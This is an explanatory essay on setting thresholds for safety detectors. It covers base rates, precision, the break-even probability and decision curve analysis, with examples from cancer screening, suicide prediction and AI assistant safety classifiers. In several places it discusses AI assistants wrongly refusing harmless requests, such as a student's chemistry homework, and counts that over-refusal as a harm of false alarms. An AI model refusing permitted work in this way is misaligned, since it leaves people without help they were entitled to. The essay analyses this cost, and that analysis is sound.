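# Designing safety interventions that stay harmless when they trigger by mistake

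## What happens when a safety system flags the wrong case

Safety systems search large numbers of cases for the few that are dangerous. Hospitals look for tumours in the mammograms of women who feel well. Social platforms look for threats and fraud among ordinary posts, and companies that run AI assistants look for users who are planning an attack or thinking about suicide. A system that finds most of the dangerous cases also flags harmless ones. A hospital then calls a healthy woman back for more tests, a platform takes down a joke, or an assistant refuses to help a student with chemistry homework. How many people this happens to, and how badly it affects them, depends on when designers choose to flag a case and what they choose to do afterwards.

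### From a score to a flag

The detector is the part of the system that judges cases. It can be a classifier (software that sorts items into categories), a blood test or a human screener. It gives each case a score, and a higher score means more reason for suspicion. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use the example of pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with the eye disease glaucoma. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes measure from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 25 could therefore come from either kind of eye, and the pressure reading alone cannot show which.

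To turn scores into decisions, the designer picks a threshold, and the system acts on any case that scores at or above it. In *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, a spam filter scores one email 0.51 and another 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 sends both emails to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the second. A case that reaches the threshold gets a flag, and a flag on a harmless case is a false positive, or false alarm. Lowering the threshold makes the filter more sensitive, so it catches more spam but also misfiles more ordinary mail.

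Four numbers describe how a detector performs in use. To illustrate them, suppose an inbox receives 1,000 emails and 200 are spam.

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. ("Real" means that the thing the detector looks for is actually there.)
- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. If the filter catches 180 of the 200 spam emails, its recall is 90%.
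- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. If 8 of the 800 ordinary emails land in the spam folder, it is 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real. The spam folder now holds 188 emails, 180 of them spam, so precision is about 96%.

The last two are easy to mix up. A false-positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless cases get flagged, not that 1% of flags are wrong. At that rate, the number of wrong flags depends on how many harmless cases there are.

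### A million conversations

Suppose a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate is used to look for something rare. An AI company scans 1,000,000 conversations for signs of danger, and 1,000 of them are real cases, a base rate of 0.1%. With a recall of 90%, the detector flags 900 of the real cases and misses 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless conversations. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations are real cases, so precision is about 8%, and roughly eleven out of every twelve conversations the system acts on are harmless.

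These round numbers are plausible. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The detector's two rates are close to those *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) reports for a commercial text-safety service tested on artificial English messages.

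Nothing about the detector got worse between the inbox and the million conversations. What changed is that harmless cases now outnumber real ones by 999 to 1, and 1% of a huge group is more than 90% of a tiny one. In symbols, with base rate p, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The same result is easier to see in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a conversation is a real case are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by R/F, which is 90 here, and brings them to about 1 to 11. A flagged conversation is therefore more than eighty times as likely to be a real case as one picked at random, but it is still probably harmless.

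Ignoring the base rate, or how common something is, when interpreting a test result is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a patient who tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones, yet the patient's chance of having the disease is only about 1%, which most people find surprising. The paper then applies the same calculation to software that detects break-ins on a small computer network. The network writes a million log records a day, of which perhaps twenty come from intruders. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

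When danger is rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. If the detector in the running example caught all 1,000 real cases but its false-positive rate stayed at 1%, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping recall at 90% would raise precision to 47%.

Two common ways of reporting a detector's quality hide all this. One is accuracy, the share of all cases the detector judges correctly. The detector in the running example scores 99.0%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 99.9% and help nobody. Google also warns in its course that accuracy can make a useless model look excellent when real cases are rare.

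The other is to test on a set with as many real cases as harmless ones. On 1,000 of each, the same detector would raise 900 true flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. Tuzhykov points out that even if the false-positive rate looks small on such a set, most of the flags a moderator sees can still be wrong. A precision figure is incomplete without the base rate, which largely determines it.

The base rate also differs between groups of people. Swets and colleagues cite estimates of HIV infection that range from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. A test with the running example's recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of under 3% in the first group and about 99% in the second.

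### Moving the threshold and improving the detector

A company that wants to miss fewer than 100 real cases can lower the threshold. The table shows what might happen. The second row is the running example, and the other rows use invented rates, though the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 75% | 0.3% | 750 | 2,997 | 20% |
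| Running example | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 3% | 950 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Better detector | 95% | 0.3% | 950 | 2,997 | 24% |

From the first row to the third, recall rises and precision falls. This is the usual pattern, because the cases just below any threshold are more ambiguous than the ones above it. Google notes that raising the threshold typically raises precision but is not guaranteed to do so at every step. The false-positive rate is more predictable than precision. A lower threshold can only add flags, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. OpenAI accepts the trade-off: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives."

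Lowering the threshold from the running example adds 20,030 flags, of which 50, or about one in 400, are correct. The overall precision of 3% makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because it also counts the 900 real cases that were already flagged. Someone deciding whether to lower the threshold should use the one-in-400 figure, since the extra flags are all that would change.

A better detector can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, while moving the threshold only changes how the errors divide between them. Suppose the eye clinic adds a photograph of the optic nerve to the pressure reading. Some healthy eyes with high pressure will now look healthy, and some diseased eyes with low pressure will look diseased, so the two groups overlap less. The clinic can then catch more disease while raising fewer false alarms, as in the last row of the table, where recall and precision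 are both higher than in the running example.

A comparison of two detectors has to hold something fixed, or the one with the lower threshold will seem to catch more. Researchers often set a limit on the false-positive rate and count how many real cases each detector finds within it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on a model that reviews conversations for harmful content, uses a limit of 5%. This method requires detectors that output scores, because users can't adjust the built-in threshold of a detector that returns only "harmful" or "safe".

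Even with the better detector in the table, three flags in four are false. Better detection helps a lot, but with a base rate this low, designers should plan for most flags to fall on harmless people and think hard about what happens to them.

### When to flag and what to do next

In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread online. Someone had slowed the footage down so that she seemed drunk. *Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) describes how three companies responded. YouTube removed the video. Twitter left it up. Facebook also left it up, but showed people who were about to share it a notice with links to fact-checkers.

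Goldman uses the case to separate the question of whether a post breaks a rule from the question of what the service should do if it does. Debates about moderation tend to treat these as one question, and many laws assume that the service should always remove a post that breaks a rule. The same distinction applies to any safety system. Detection ends with a flag, and the response (or intervention) is whatever the system does next. AI companies already use more than one response. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, passes some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and blocks others.

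In the running example, precision is 8% however the system responds to a flag, but the harm to people in the 9,990 harmless conversations depends on that response. Closing the account seriously harms anyone flagged by mistake, while a line with a helpline number at the end of an answer may take most of them only a second or two to read.

Designers often choose a detector's threshold with one response in mind, then treat it as fixed even if the response changes. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a paper on classifiers for AI safety, starts from a system that blocks the queries it flags and argues that such systems need very low false-positive rates, often below 1%. That limit is sensible for blocking, but a system that only shows a message may not need it.

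Early HIV tests show what can go wrong when the response to a positive result changes but the threshold does not. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers set the thresholds when blood banks were using the tests to screen donations, so a false alarm meant throwing away a pint of good blood. When doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, a false alarm meant further tests for someone who was not infected. The thresholds stayed the same, though Swets and colleagues thought the difference in consequences was large enough to call for some change.

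In breast cancer screening, a newer needle biopsy was less invasive than the older procedure, so a false alarm did less harm to the patient. Swets and colleagues thought radiologists might have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious as a result, but they had no data to check this.

That guess contains the question that designers of safety systems now face. If the response is milder, may the threshold be lower?

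Suppose the company in the running example replaces a block with a short message and moves to the lower threshold in the table. The system now interrupts 29,970 harmless conversations instead of 9,990, three times as many. If the message harms each person less than a third as much as the block did, the total harm to harmless users goes down, and the system reaches 50 more people in real danger. But the message may do less for the 950 real cases than the block did for the 900, in which case the company has given up some protection to get those gains. Responding does more good than harm when the probability of real danger is above a break-even point, which depends on how the harm in a harmless case compares with the good in a real one. A response that looks mild to its designer may not be mild for the person who gets it, and only evidence from those people can settle that.

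Medicine, content moderation and AI assistants all face this question because most of the people they examine are fine, their detectors are imperfect, and they have a choice of responses. A doctor can order a biopsy or a repeat scan in six months. A platform can delete a post or put a notice on it. An AI assistant can refuse a request, which is over-refusal if the request was harmless, or answer it in part. The fields differ in whether people try to evade detection, which matters when one field borrows from another. A patient with cancer generally wants the doctor to find it, whereas someone who wants an assistant's help with a cyberattack may reword the request until it gets through.

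## Working out how sensitive the detector may be

To work out how low it can set its threshold, a company needs two quantities. The benefit, B, is the good a response does when the case is real. The harm, H, is the damage it does when the case is harmless, averaged over everyone who gets the response by mistake, including the rare severe outcomes as well as the common trivial ones. Both are measured relative to doing nothing and must be in the same unit, though the choice of unit hardly matters.

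### The break-even probability

Out of 100 conversations that each have a 10% chance of being real, about 10 will be real and 90 harmless. Responding to all of them does 10B of good and 90H of harm. For a single conversation with probability p of being real, the expected good is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, so responding is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)H

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > H − pH. Moving pH across gives p(H + B) > H, and dividing by H + B leaves

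p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Equivalently, the company should respond when the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are above H/B. If a response does nine times as much good in a real case as harm in a harmless one, the company should respond whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, even though most people just above that level are fine.

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published this rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They wrote it for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their definitions. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating a patient who does not. Side effects in sick patients are therefore subtracted from B and do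 not count towards H. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) lists the conditions that keep the original setting simple, including a single possible illness and a well-defined treatment that works.

In computer science, Elkan (2001) derives an equivalent threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starting from a table of four costs, one for each combination of what the classifier decides and what is true. Elkan points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also shows that the decision depends on the four costs only through a single number, which here is the ratio of B to H. A company therefore only has to decide how many needless interruptions it would accept in exchange for one useful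 one, which is still hard but easier than assigning a value to a prevented suicide.

Elkan warns against measuring different outcomes from different starting points. Suppose reaching someone in danger has a benefit of 100 and a false alarm does 20 in harm, which gives a break-even of 16.7%. A designer might count the rescue as a benefit of responding and then count the missed rescue again as a harm of doing nothing. This double counting raises B to 200 and lowers the break-even to 9.1%, so the system flags people whose probability of being in danger is too low to justify a response.

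The ratio can also vary from case to case, even when the response stays the same. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank on top of the money saved, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance plus 2% of the payment in lost profit. Refusing therefore breaks even at a 15.5% probability of fraud for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment. The break-even is lower for the larger payment because the bank would lose more to fraud, while the cost of annoying the customer stays the same.

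### Three responses compared

The figures below are invented. The strong response ends the conversation, the gentle one shows a short message with a helpline number, and the weak one shows a generic warning page that people must click through. The last four columns give the expected value of responding, pB − (1 − p)H, at different values of p, the probability of real danger.

| Response | B | H | Break-even | p = 1% | p = 8% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
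|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 20 | 16.7% | −18.8 | −10.4 | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| Gentle | 40 | 1 | 2.4% | −0.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| Weak | 20 | 4 | 16.7% | −3.8 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

The gentle response keeps 40% of the strong response's benefit and only 5% of its harm, so the break-even odds fall by a factor of eight, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 40. The warning page does a fifth of the harm of ending the conversation, but it also has only a fifth of the benefit, so its break-even odds are still 1 in 5. A company that switched to the warning page and lowered the threshold because it thought the page would hardly bother anyone would make things worse.

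A milder response may have a lower threshold only if it reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit. Designers can easily forget the loss of benefit, because they can see that a message is less intrusive than a block but need a study to find out how much good it does.

In medicine, low harm can justify a low threshold for using a procedure. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, think it would be hard to justify a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk below 2 or 3%, because the procedure is invasive and painful and can cause sepsis. They find such a low threshold plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer.

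Raising an intervention's benefit lowers the threshold for using it as effectively as reducing its harm. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented one in five, it would be worth taking at a risk of 5% or more. A safety team can therefore justify a lower threshold by making a message more useful to people in danger, even if the message annoys everyone else as much as before.

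Some designers simply assume that the harm is small. *Preparing for the bedside* reports that the developers of a model for predicting postpartum depression set its risk threshold below 0.5 to catch more patients, assuming that the follow-up would do minimal harm at a tolerable cost. This is the right form of argument, because a threshold of 0.5 is correct only when H equals B, and few people would weigh an unneeded follow-up as heavily as a missed depression. But the argument depends on the assumption about harm, which somebody should check if the threshold goes much lower.

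### When both responses are available

A company can usually respond differently to different flags. If it can show a message instead of ending a conversation, the break-even point for ending it is no longer the right test, because that test compares ending the conversation only with doing nothing.

With the figures above, ending the conversation is worth 120p − 20 and showing the message is worth 41p − 1. These are equal when 79p = 19, or p = 24.1%. The company should do nothing below 2.4%, show the message between 2.4% and 24.1%, and end the conversation above that. Without the message as an option, it would end every conversation above 16.7%. Adding the message therefore lets the company intervene at lower probabilities, while raising the probability needed to end a conversation. For example, someone with a 20% chance of being a real case would now see a helpline number instead of having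 the conversation ended.

The 24.1% comes from applying the same formula to the differences between the two responses. Moving up from the message to the strong response adds 19 to the harm in a harmless case and 60 to the benefit in a real one, and 19/(19 + 60) is 24.1%. Designers can use this rule for any step up to a stronger response by entering the harm and benefit that the step adds.

The warning page does less good than the message and more harm, so it is not the best choice at any probability. Even if the company had no message to offer, the warning page would be worth exactly a fifth as much as ending the conversation at every probability, so ending the conversation would be better whenever either was worth using.

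Pauker and Kassirer had worked out a similar scheme with two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below a "testing" threshold, the doctor leaves the patient untreated, and above a "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats immediately. In between, the doctor orders a test and decides based on the result. Unlike a helpline message, a test is valuable for what the doctor learns from it, but some gentle responses both offer support and provide information. When an assistant asks a worried-sounding user how they are doing, it is offering support, and the reply may show whether anything stronger is necessary.

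### Adding up the good and the harm

The break-even formula deals with one case at a time. To compare whole detectors or settings, researchers use a quantity called net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin made the basis of a method they introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). With n cases in total and a break-even probability t,

net benefit = (true flags / n) − (false flags / n) × t / (1 − t)

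The last factor is H/B, the number of real cases that one false alarm cancels out. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer needs to work out the profit from buying in euros and selling in dollars. The result is measured in true flags, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 real cases per 100 people with no false alarms.

In the running example, the detector scans a million conversations and raises 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones. For the strong response, H/B is 1/5, so the net benefit per million is 900 − 9,990/5, or −1,098, and the company would do better to switch the system off. For the gentle response, H/B is 1/40, so the same flags give a net benefit of 900 − 9,990/40, or about 650.

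The same calculation for the other settings has a less convenient result.

| Setting | True flags | False flags | Net benefit, strong response | Net benefit, gentle response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 750 | 2,997 | 151 | 675 |
| Running example | 900 | 9,990 | −1,098 | 650 |
| Lower threshold | 950 | 29,970 | −5,044 | 201 |
| Better detector | 950 | 2,997 | 351 | 875 |

(Each column counts true flags for its own response. To compare across columns, multiply by B, which is 100 for the strong response and 40 for the gentle one.)

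With the gentle response, all three of the original detector's settings are worth having, but the highest threshold is still slightly the best. Moving from the highest threshold to the one in the running example adds 150 real cases and 6,993 false alarms, so 2.1% of the additional flags are real, just below the 2.4% needed for the response to do more good than harm. Of the flags added by then moving to the lowest threshold, only 0.25% are real. To justify that threshold, a response would have to do about 400 times as much good in a real case as harm in a harmless one, and the gentle response in this example does only 40 times as much.

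A gentle response therefore makes it reasonable to flag less likely cases, but only if the detector can find some that are worth flagging. A company whose detector gives a continuous score could probably do better than any of these settings by choosing a threshold between those in the first two rows. Improving the detector would help more. With the gentle response, an improved detector adds 200 to the net benefit at the higher threshold, far more than any adjustment of the threshold does.

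People will disagree about the ratio that all of this depends on, and decision curve analysis is a way of handling that disagreement. The researcher calculates net benefit for a range of break-even probabilities and plots it as a curve, along with lines for responding to everyone and responding to no one. A detector is worth using where its curve lies above both lines. In a hypothetical prostate study from Vickers and colleagues, a prediction model is the best guide to who needs a biopsy, except for people so worried about cancer that they would accept one at a risk below 2 or 3%. Those people would do better to have the biopsy without using the model.

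The curves show that the running example's threshold is the best of the three for break-evens between 0.25% and 2.1%, and the higher threshold is best for those between 2.1% and 20%. Above 20%, none of the three is worth using. Colleagues who disagree about whether a message breaks even at 3% or 10% don't need to settle it, because they would choose the same setting either way. Showing the gentle message to all one million users would have a net benefit of about −24,000, so even a very mild response can be a bad idea when nearly everyone who receives it is fine.

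### Conditions the formula depends on

The p in the formula is a real probability, so about 5% of the cases that a detector scores at 5% should turn out to be real. A detector for which this holds at every level is well calibrated, but many detectors are not. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, usually gives scores too close to 0 or 1, even though it tends to rank cases in the right order. *Iris Content Guard* reports that the verdict probabilities of AI models that reason before giving a verdict also cluster near 0 or 1, which makes it hard to adjust a threshold finely. Common measures of how well a detector ranks cases do not show whether its probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues note that if a hospital divided every predicted cancer risk by ten, the ranking would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would be told that his risk was 4%.

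A shift in the base rate can do even more damage. Elkan gives a formula for correcting it, which applies if dangerous and harmless cases each look the same as in training and only their proportions have changed. Suppose a company trains its detector on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, then uses it where one in 1,000 is dangerous. A score of 0.9, which meant odds of 9 to 1 in training, now means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. That is too low even for the gentle message, which breaks even at 2.4% and so needs a score of about 0.96. The strong response needs about 0.995. It is safer than relying on the formula to have people check a sample of the company's own conversations that score close to the proposed threshold. If fewer than one in 41 is dangerous, the threshold is too low for the gentle message.

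The formula also assumes that responding to one case takes no resources away from another. That is roughly true of an automatic message, but not when a person has to review every flag. Suppose a team can review 4,000 conversations in the time it takes to scan a million. It can keep up with the 3,747 flags from the higher threshold, but the 10,890 flags in the running example will leave it with a growing backlog. Each additional flag then delays a more promising one, and the threshold has to be set by how many flags the team can review, however low the break-even may be.

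Finally, B and H have to stay constant once the system is running. As people with bad intentions learn to evade the detector, the share of harmless people in the flagged group goes up. A message may also do less good as people see it repeatedly.

### Harms that some people refuse to trade

The requirement to put every outcome on one scale draws the strongest objections. Gouvernet and colleagues count a common scale as an advantage of the method because it makes very different actions comparable, but they add that every way of expressing costs and benefits is open to criticism. It is fairly easy to estimate the money a treatment saves, but not the value of a longer life. People are also poor at judging probabilities and at measuring how much they care about an outcome. Gouvernet and colleagues report that doctors have always been reluctant to let costs influence treatment.

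The objection goes deeper when one person bears the harm and others get the benefit. Pauker and Kassirer's patient may gain or suffer from treatment, as may a possibly suicidal user who is shown a helpline number. But when an assistant blocks a chemistry student in order to stop a poisoner, the student is harmed for the benefit of strangers. Many people would say that some ways of treating a person who has done nothing wrong are unacceptable, however much strangers benefit. Sending armed police to a harmless user's home is an obvious example.

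Vickers and colleagues address what to do if nobody knows the right threshold. They point out that nobody can use a model to make decisions without one, since a predicted risk of 40% is no help to a doctor who can't say whether 40% is a lot. Whoever picks a threshold accepts some number of false alarms per real case. Someone who refuses to state that number still makes the trade-off, but hides it from anyone who might disagree. The only ways to avoid the trade-off are to respond to everyone or to no one.

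I think this reply shows only that a system in use has an exchange rate. It leaves open whether every response should be open to exchange.

A company can rule out some responses regardless of the formula's result, and use the formula to choose among the rest. It can also allow for people who weigh the same outcomes differently, as Djulbegovic and colleagues do by adding a term to the medical formula. With that term, a patient who minds the side effects of the heart drug described above twice as much as its designers expected should take it only if their risk is at least 20%, rather than 10%.

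### An applied case: predicting suicide attempts

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether false alarms make suicide prediction useless. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides happened in the low-risk group. They conclude that risk assessment cannot be a practical basis for intervention, and that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using these assessments for prediction, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*.

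By the break-even formula, whether a precision of 3.7% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate prediction would have to be for each of two responses to be cost-effective. They simulated US adults who have a primary care doctor, divided them into 1,000 levels of suicide risk, and followed them year by year for the rest of their lives. Everyone the simulated detector flagged had an extra $76 appointment and was then offered help.

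The cheaper intervention was a written safety plan followed by a few phone calls, and the more expensive one was a course of about twelve sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Ross and colleagues took the effects from pooled clinical trials and assumed that they lasted a year. To compare money with health, they counted a programme as good value if it cost the health system at most $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is.

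| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care cost per patient per year | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in risk of a suicide attempt | 17% | 53% |
| Recall needed, at a false-positive rate of 5% | 17% | 36% |
| Precision needed for predicting attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Cost per QALY if recall is 25% | $107,000 | $221,000 |

Both responses require very little precision because a suicide attempt is so serious, and the cheap response requires about half as much precision as the costly one. This is the pattern we would expect from the three-response example. At a recall of 25%, the programme with phone calls costs about a sixth as much as the one with CBT and produces about a third of the health gain. Cost falls by a larger proportion than benefit, so the required precision is lower.

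Using calls instead of CBT lowers the required precision by less than the difference in price would lead one to expect. The calls cost an eleventh as much as CBT, but every flagged patient also needs a $76 appointment, whichever treatment follows. When a response is cheap, the steps around it can make up most of the remaining cost. When Ross and colleagues halved the price of the treatment, the precision needed for CBT fell from 1.7% to 0.9%, while for the calls it fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%.

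The advantage of the calls is also fragile. If they prevented half as many attempts as the trials suggest, they would need a precision of 1.6%, almost the same as CBT, and would be like the weak response in the earlier example. This could easily be the case, because the range of uncertainty around the 17% reduction runs from 3% to 29%. Halving or doubling the population's suicide risk barely changed the precision required, as the formula implies, because the base rate appears in neither H nor B. But it did change how good the detector had to be to reach that precision. At half the risk, the recall needed for the calls doubled to 34%.

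Ross and colleagues compared each response with usual care, so 1.7% is the threshold at which CBT becomes a better choice than usual care. The threshold should be higher where the phone calls are already offered. Their figures for a recall of 25% imply that moving from calls to CBT costs about $850 more per person over a lifetime and adds about 0.003 QALYs. That is roughly $280,000 per QALY, well over the limit.

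Three existing prediction models had recalls of 26%, 33% and 48% at the same false-positive rate. All three pass the test for phone calls, but only the last clearly passes the test for CBT. Ross and colleagues thought this justified only pilot projects. Most of the trials behind their estimates involved people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Nobody had shown that the same help works for patients a computer flags when they see a doctor about something else.

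Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, write that one prediction model may be worth using for one intervention and not for another. Low precision may not be a problem, they write, if being classed as high risk does people no harm. Ross and colleagues could not test that condition because they had no data from primary care on harms such as stigma. They left those harms out, so their model includes only the money and patients' time that a false alarm takes up.

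## Counting the harm of a false alarm

Ross and colleagues left stigma out of their model, which in effect set it to zero. Any designer who counts only the harms that are easy to see likewise sets the others to zero. Much of the harm from a false alarm happens later and elsewhere, such as in an operating theatre or a principal's office, and the people who built the detector may never hear of it.

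One way to estimate H is to follow a wrongly flagged person from the flag onwards:

1. Put a value on the immediate cost, such as the time it takes to read a message or the loss of an answer.
2. List what the flag can set off. For each step, note who decides on it, how many harmless people get that far, and what it does to them.
3. Find out how people behave afterwards, for instance whether they keep using the service.
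4. Check who bears the errors, since an average can hide a group that suffers far more than the rest.

The first two items fit into one line of arithmetic. Call the immediate cost h₀. If a share q₁ of wrongly flagged people go on to a step that does harm h₁, and a share q₂ of those go on to another that does harm h₂, then

H = h₀ + q₁h₁ + q₁q₂h₂ + …

Changes in behaviour enter as extra terms. The hard part is finding the numbers, and medicine has measured them best.

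### Cascades of care

An odd reading on a heart trace leads to a stress test and then a catheter in the heart, which shows that nothing is wrong. Doctors call such a chain of further tests and treatments a cascade of care. Many cascades start with an incidental finding, a result that seems to call for action but is unrelated to the reason for the test.

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) sent a survey to 991 American internists (doctors who practise general adult medicine) and analysed 376 replies. Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen cascades. Most had seen some that uncovered a real problem and some that did not, but the fruitless kind was more common, with 31% of doctors seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for the useful kind.

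Most of the doctors (87%) reported some harm to patients. They reported psychological harm most often (68%), followed by the burden of treatment (65%) and financial harm (58%). Only 16% reported physical harm, and 0.2% reported a death. These are percentages of doctors who had seen each harm, not of patients who suffered it, so they can't go directly into the formula. They do help in listing which harms to count, because a designer who considered only physical injury would miss the harms that doctors see most.

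Of the surveyed doctors who had followed up their latest incidental finding, 59% said they did so because it looked clinically important, but 44% cited local custom and 31% cited worry about a lawsuit. More than half knew of no guideline for the situation. The share of people who take each further step therefore depends partly on what the person receiving the flag stands to lose by ignoring it, which a better detector does not change.

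Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, estimated the cost of one kind of cascade from the insurance records of 384,058 American men aged 70 or over who had a blood test for prostate cancer that guidelines advise against at that age. About 63% had at least one further service, usually just another blood test. For every $1 spent on the first tests, about $6 was spent on the follow-up services, and two thirds of that paid for removing the prostates of 2.4% of the men.

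Some of those men had cancer, so the $6 is not purely the cost of false alarms. It also does not show how much the tests added to total health spending. H measures the difference from doing nothing, and when Kim and colleagues compared the tested men with similar untested men, total health spending had risen slightly less in the tested group. They suggest that too few men had expensive treatment to change the total noticeably, and that the two groups may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Counting everything that followed a flag can overstate H if some of it would have happened anyway.

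### From a blood test to an operation

A trial of ovarian cancer screening provides numbers for a whole chain of events. *Effect of screening on ovarian cancer mortality* (Buys, Partridge et al., 2011) reports on 78,216 American women aged 55 to 74. Researchers randomly assigned half to yearly screening with a blood test and an ultrasound scan, and the other half to usual care. The study was part of the PLCO (prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian) cancer screening trial.

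Screening gave 3,285 women a false positive. Surgeons operated on 1,080 of them, about a third, and 163 of those women (15%) had at least one serious complication. These complications included infections, direct surgical complications, and heart or lung problems (I.M. Matters, 2011). Overall, about 5% of the women with a false positive had a serious complication from the investigation of a cancer they did not have.

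To see what this does to H, suppose that the worry and the extra appointments count as 1, a needless operation as 20 and a serious complication as a further 100. (The weights are invented, but the shares are the trial's.) Then

H = 1 + 0.33 × 20 + 0.05 × 100 ≈ 12.5

A designer who thought of the response as just a letter with a test result would have put H at about 1. The woman and her own doctor received the letter and decided what to do about it. Whoever sets the threshold for a test like this doesn't directly control how many women have surgery, but still has to count those surgeries.

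Screening showed no clear benefit. Ovarian cancer killed 118 women in the screened group and 100 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges from 18% fewer deaths with screening to 71% more, so a small benefit remains possible. If the benefit B really is zero, H/(H + B) equals 1, and no test result is suspicious enough to justify acting on it.

### Two ways of reading the same scans

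UK Biobank, a British research project that follows the health of 500,000 people, had to decide what to do when a research scan happened to show something worrying. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) tested two methods on the scans of the first 1,000 volunteers, whose average age was 62. In one, radiologists (doctors who interpret scans) reviewed every image. In the other, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist checked only those images. The radiographers had no special training in reading images.

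| | Radiologists review every scan | Radiographers flag, radiologist checks |
|---|---|---|
| People with a possibly serious finding | 179 | 18 |
| Serious final diagnosis | 21 | 5 |
| False positives | 158 | 13 |
| Precision | 11.7% | 27.8% |

The radiographers' method missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions, including three lung tumours, but spared 145 people a false alarm. Switching to full review adds 161 findings, of which 16 (9.9%) are real. By the break-even formula, full review is better only if finding a serious condition does at least nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm.

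The researchers wrote to all 179 people and their family doctors, then surveyed both for up to six months. Of the 150 people with false positives, 133 had a further test, referral or treatment. Twelve had an invasive procedure or an operation, compared with eleven of the people who turned out to be seriously ill.

How much the false alarms hurt depends on whom one asks. Nearly all the people who got one, 126 of 129, were glad to have heard about the finding. Their doctors judged that 34 of 75 had suffered more harm than benefit. Both can be right. Someone who spends weeks expecting a diagnosis of cancer and then gets the all-clear may well be grateful, and may still have had a bad few weeks and a needless endoscopy. (The doctors had reasons of their own to be unhappy, since some complained about the demands on their time.)

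Even the direct question about distress seems to have missed much of it. Of all the people surveyed, whether their findings were real or false, 21 ticked a box saying their emotional wellbeing was affected. Another 62 people, or their doctors, mentioned worry unprompted in the comments. A company that asks flagged users to rate a message should expect the ratings to understate the harm in a similar way.

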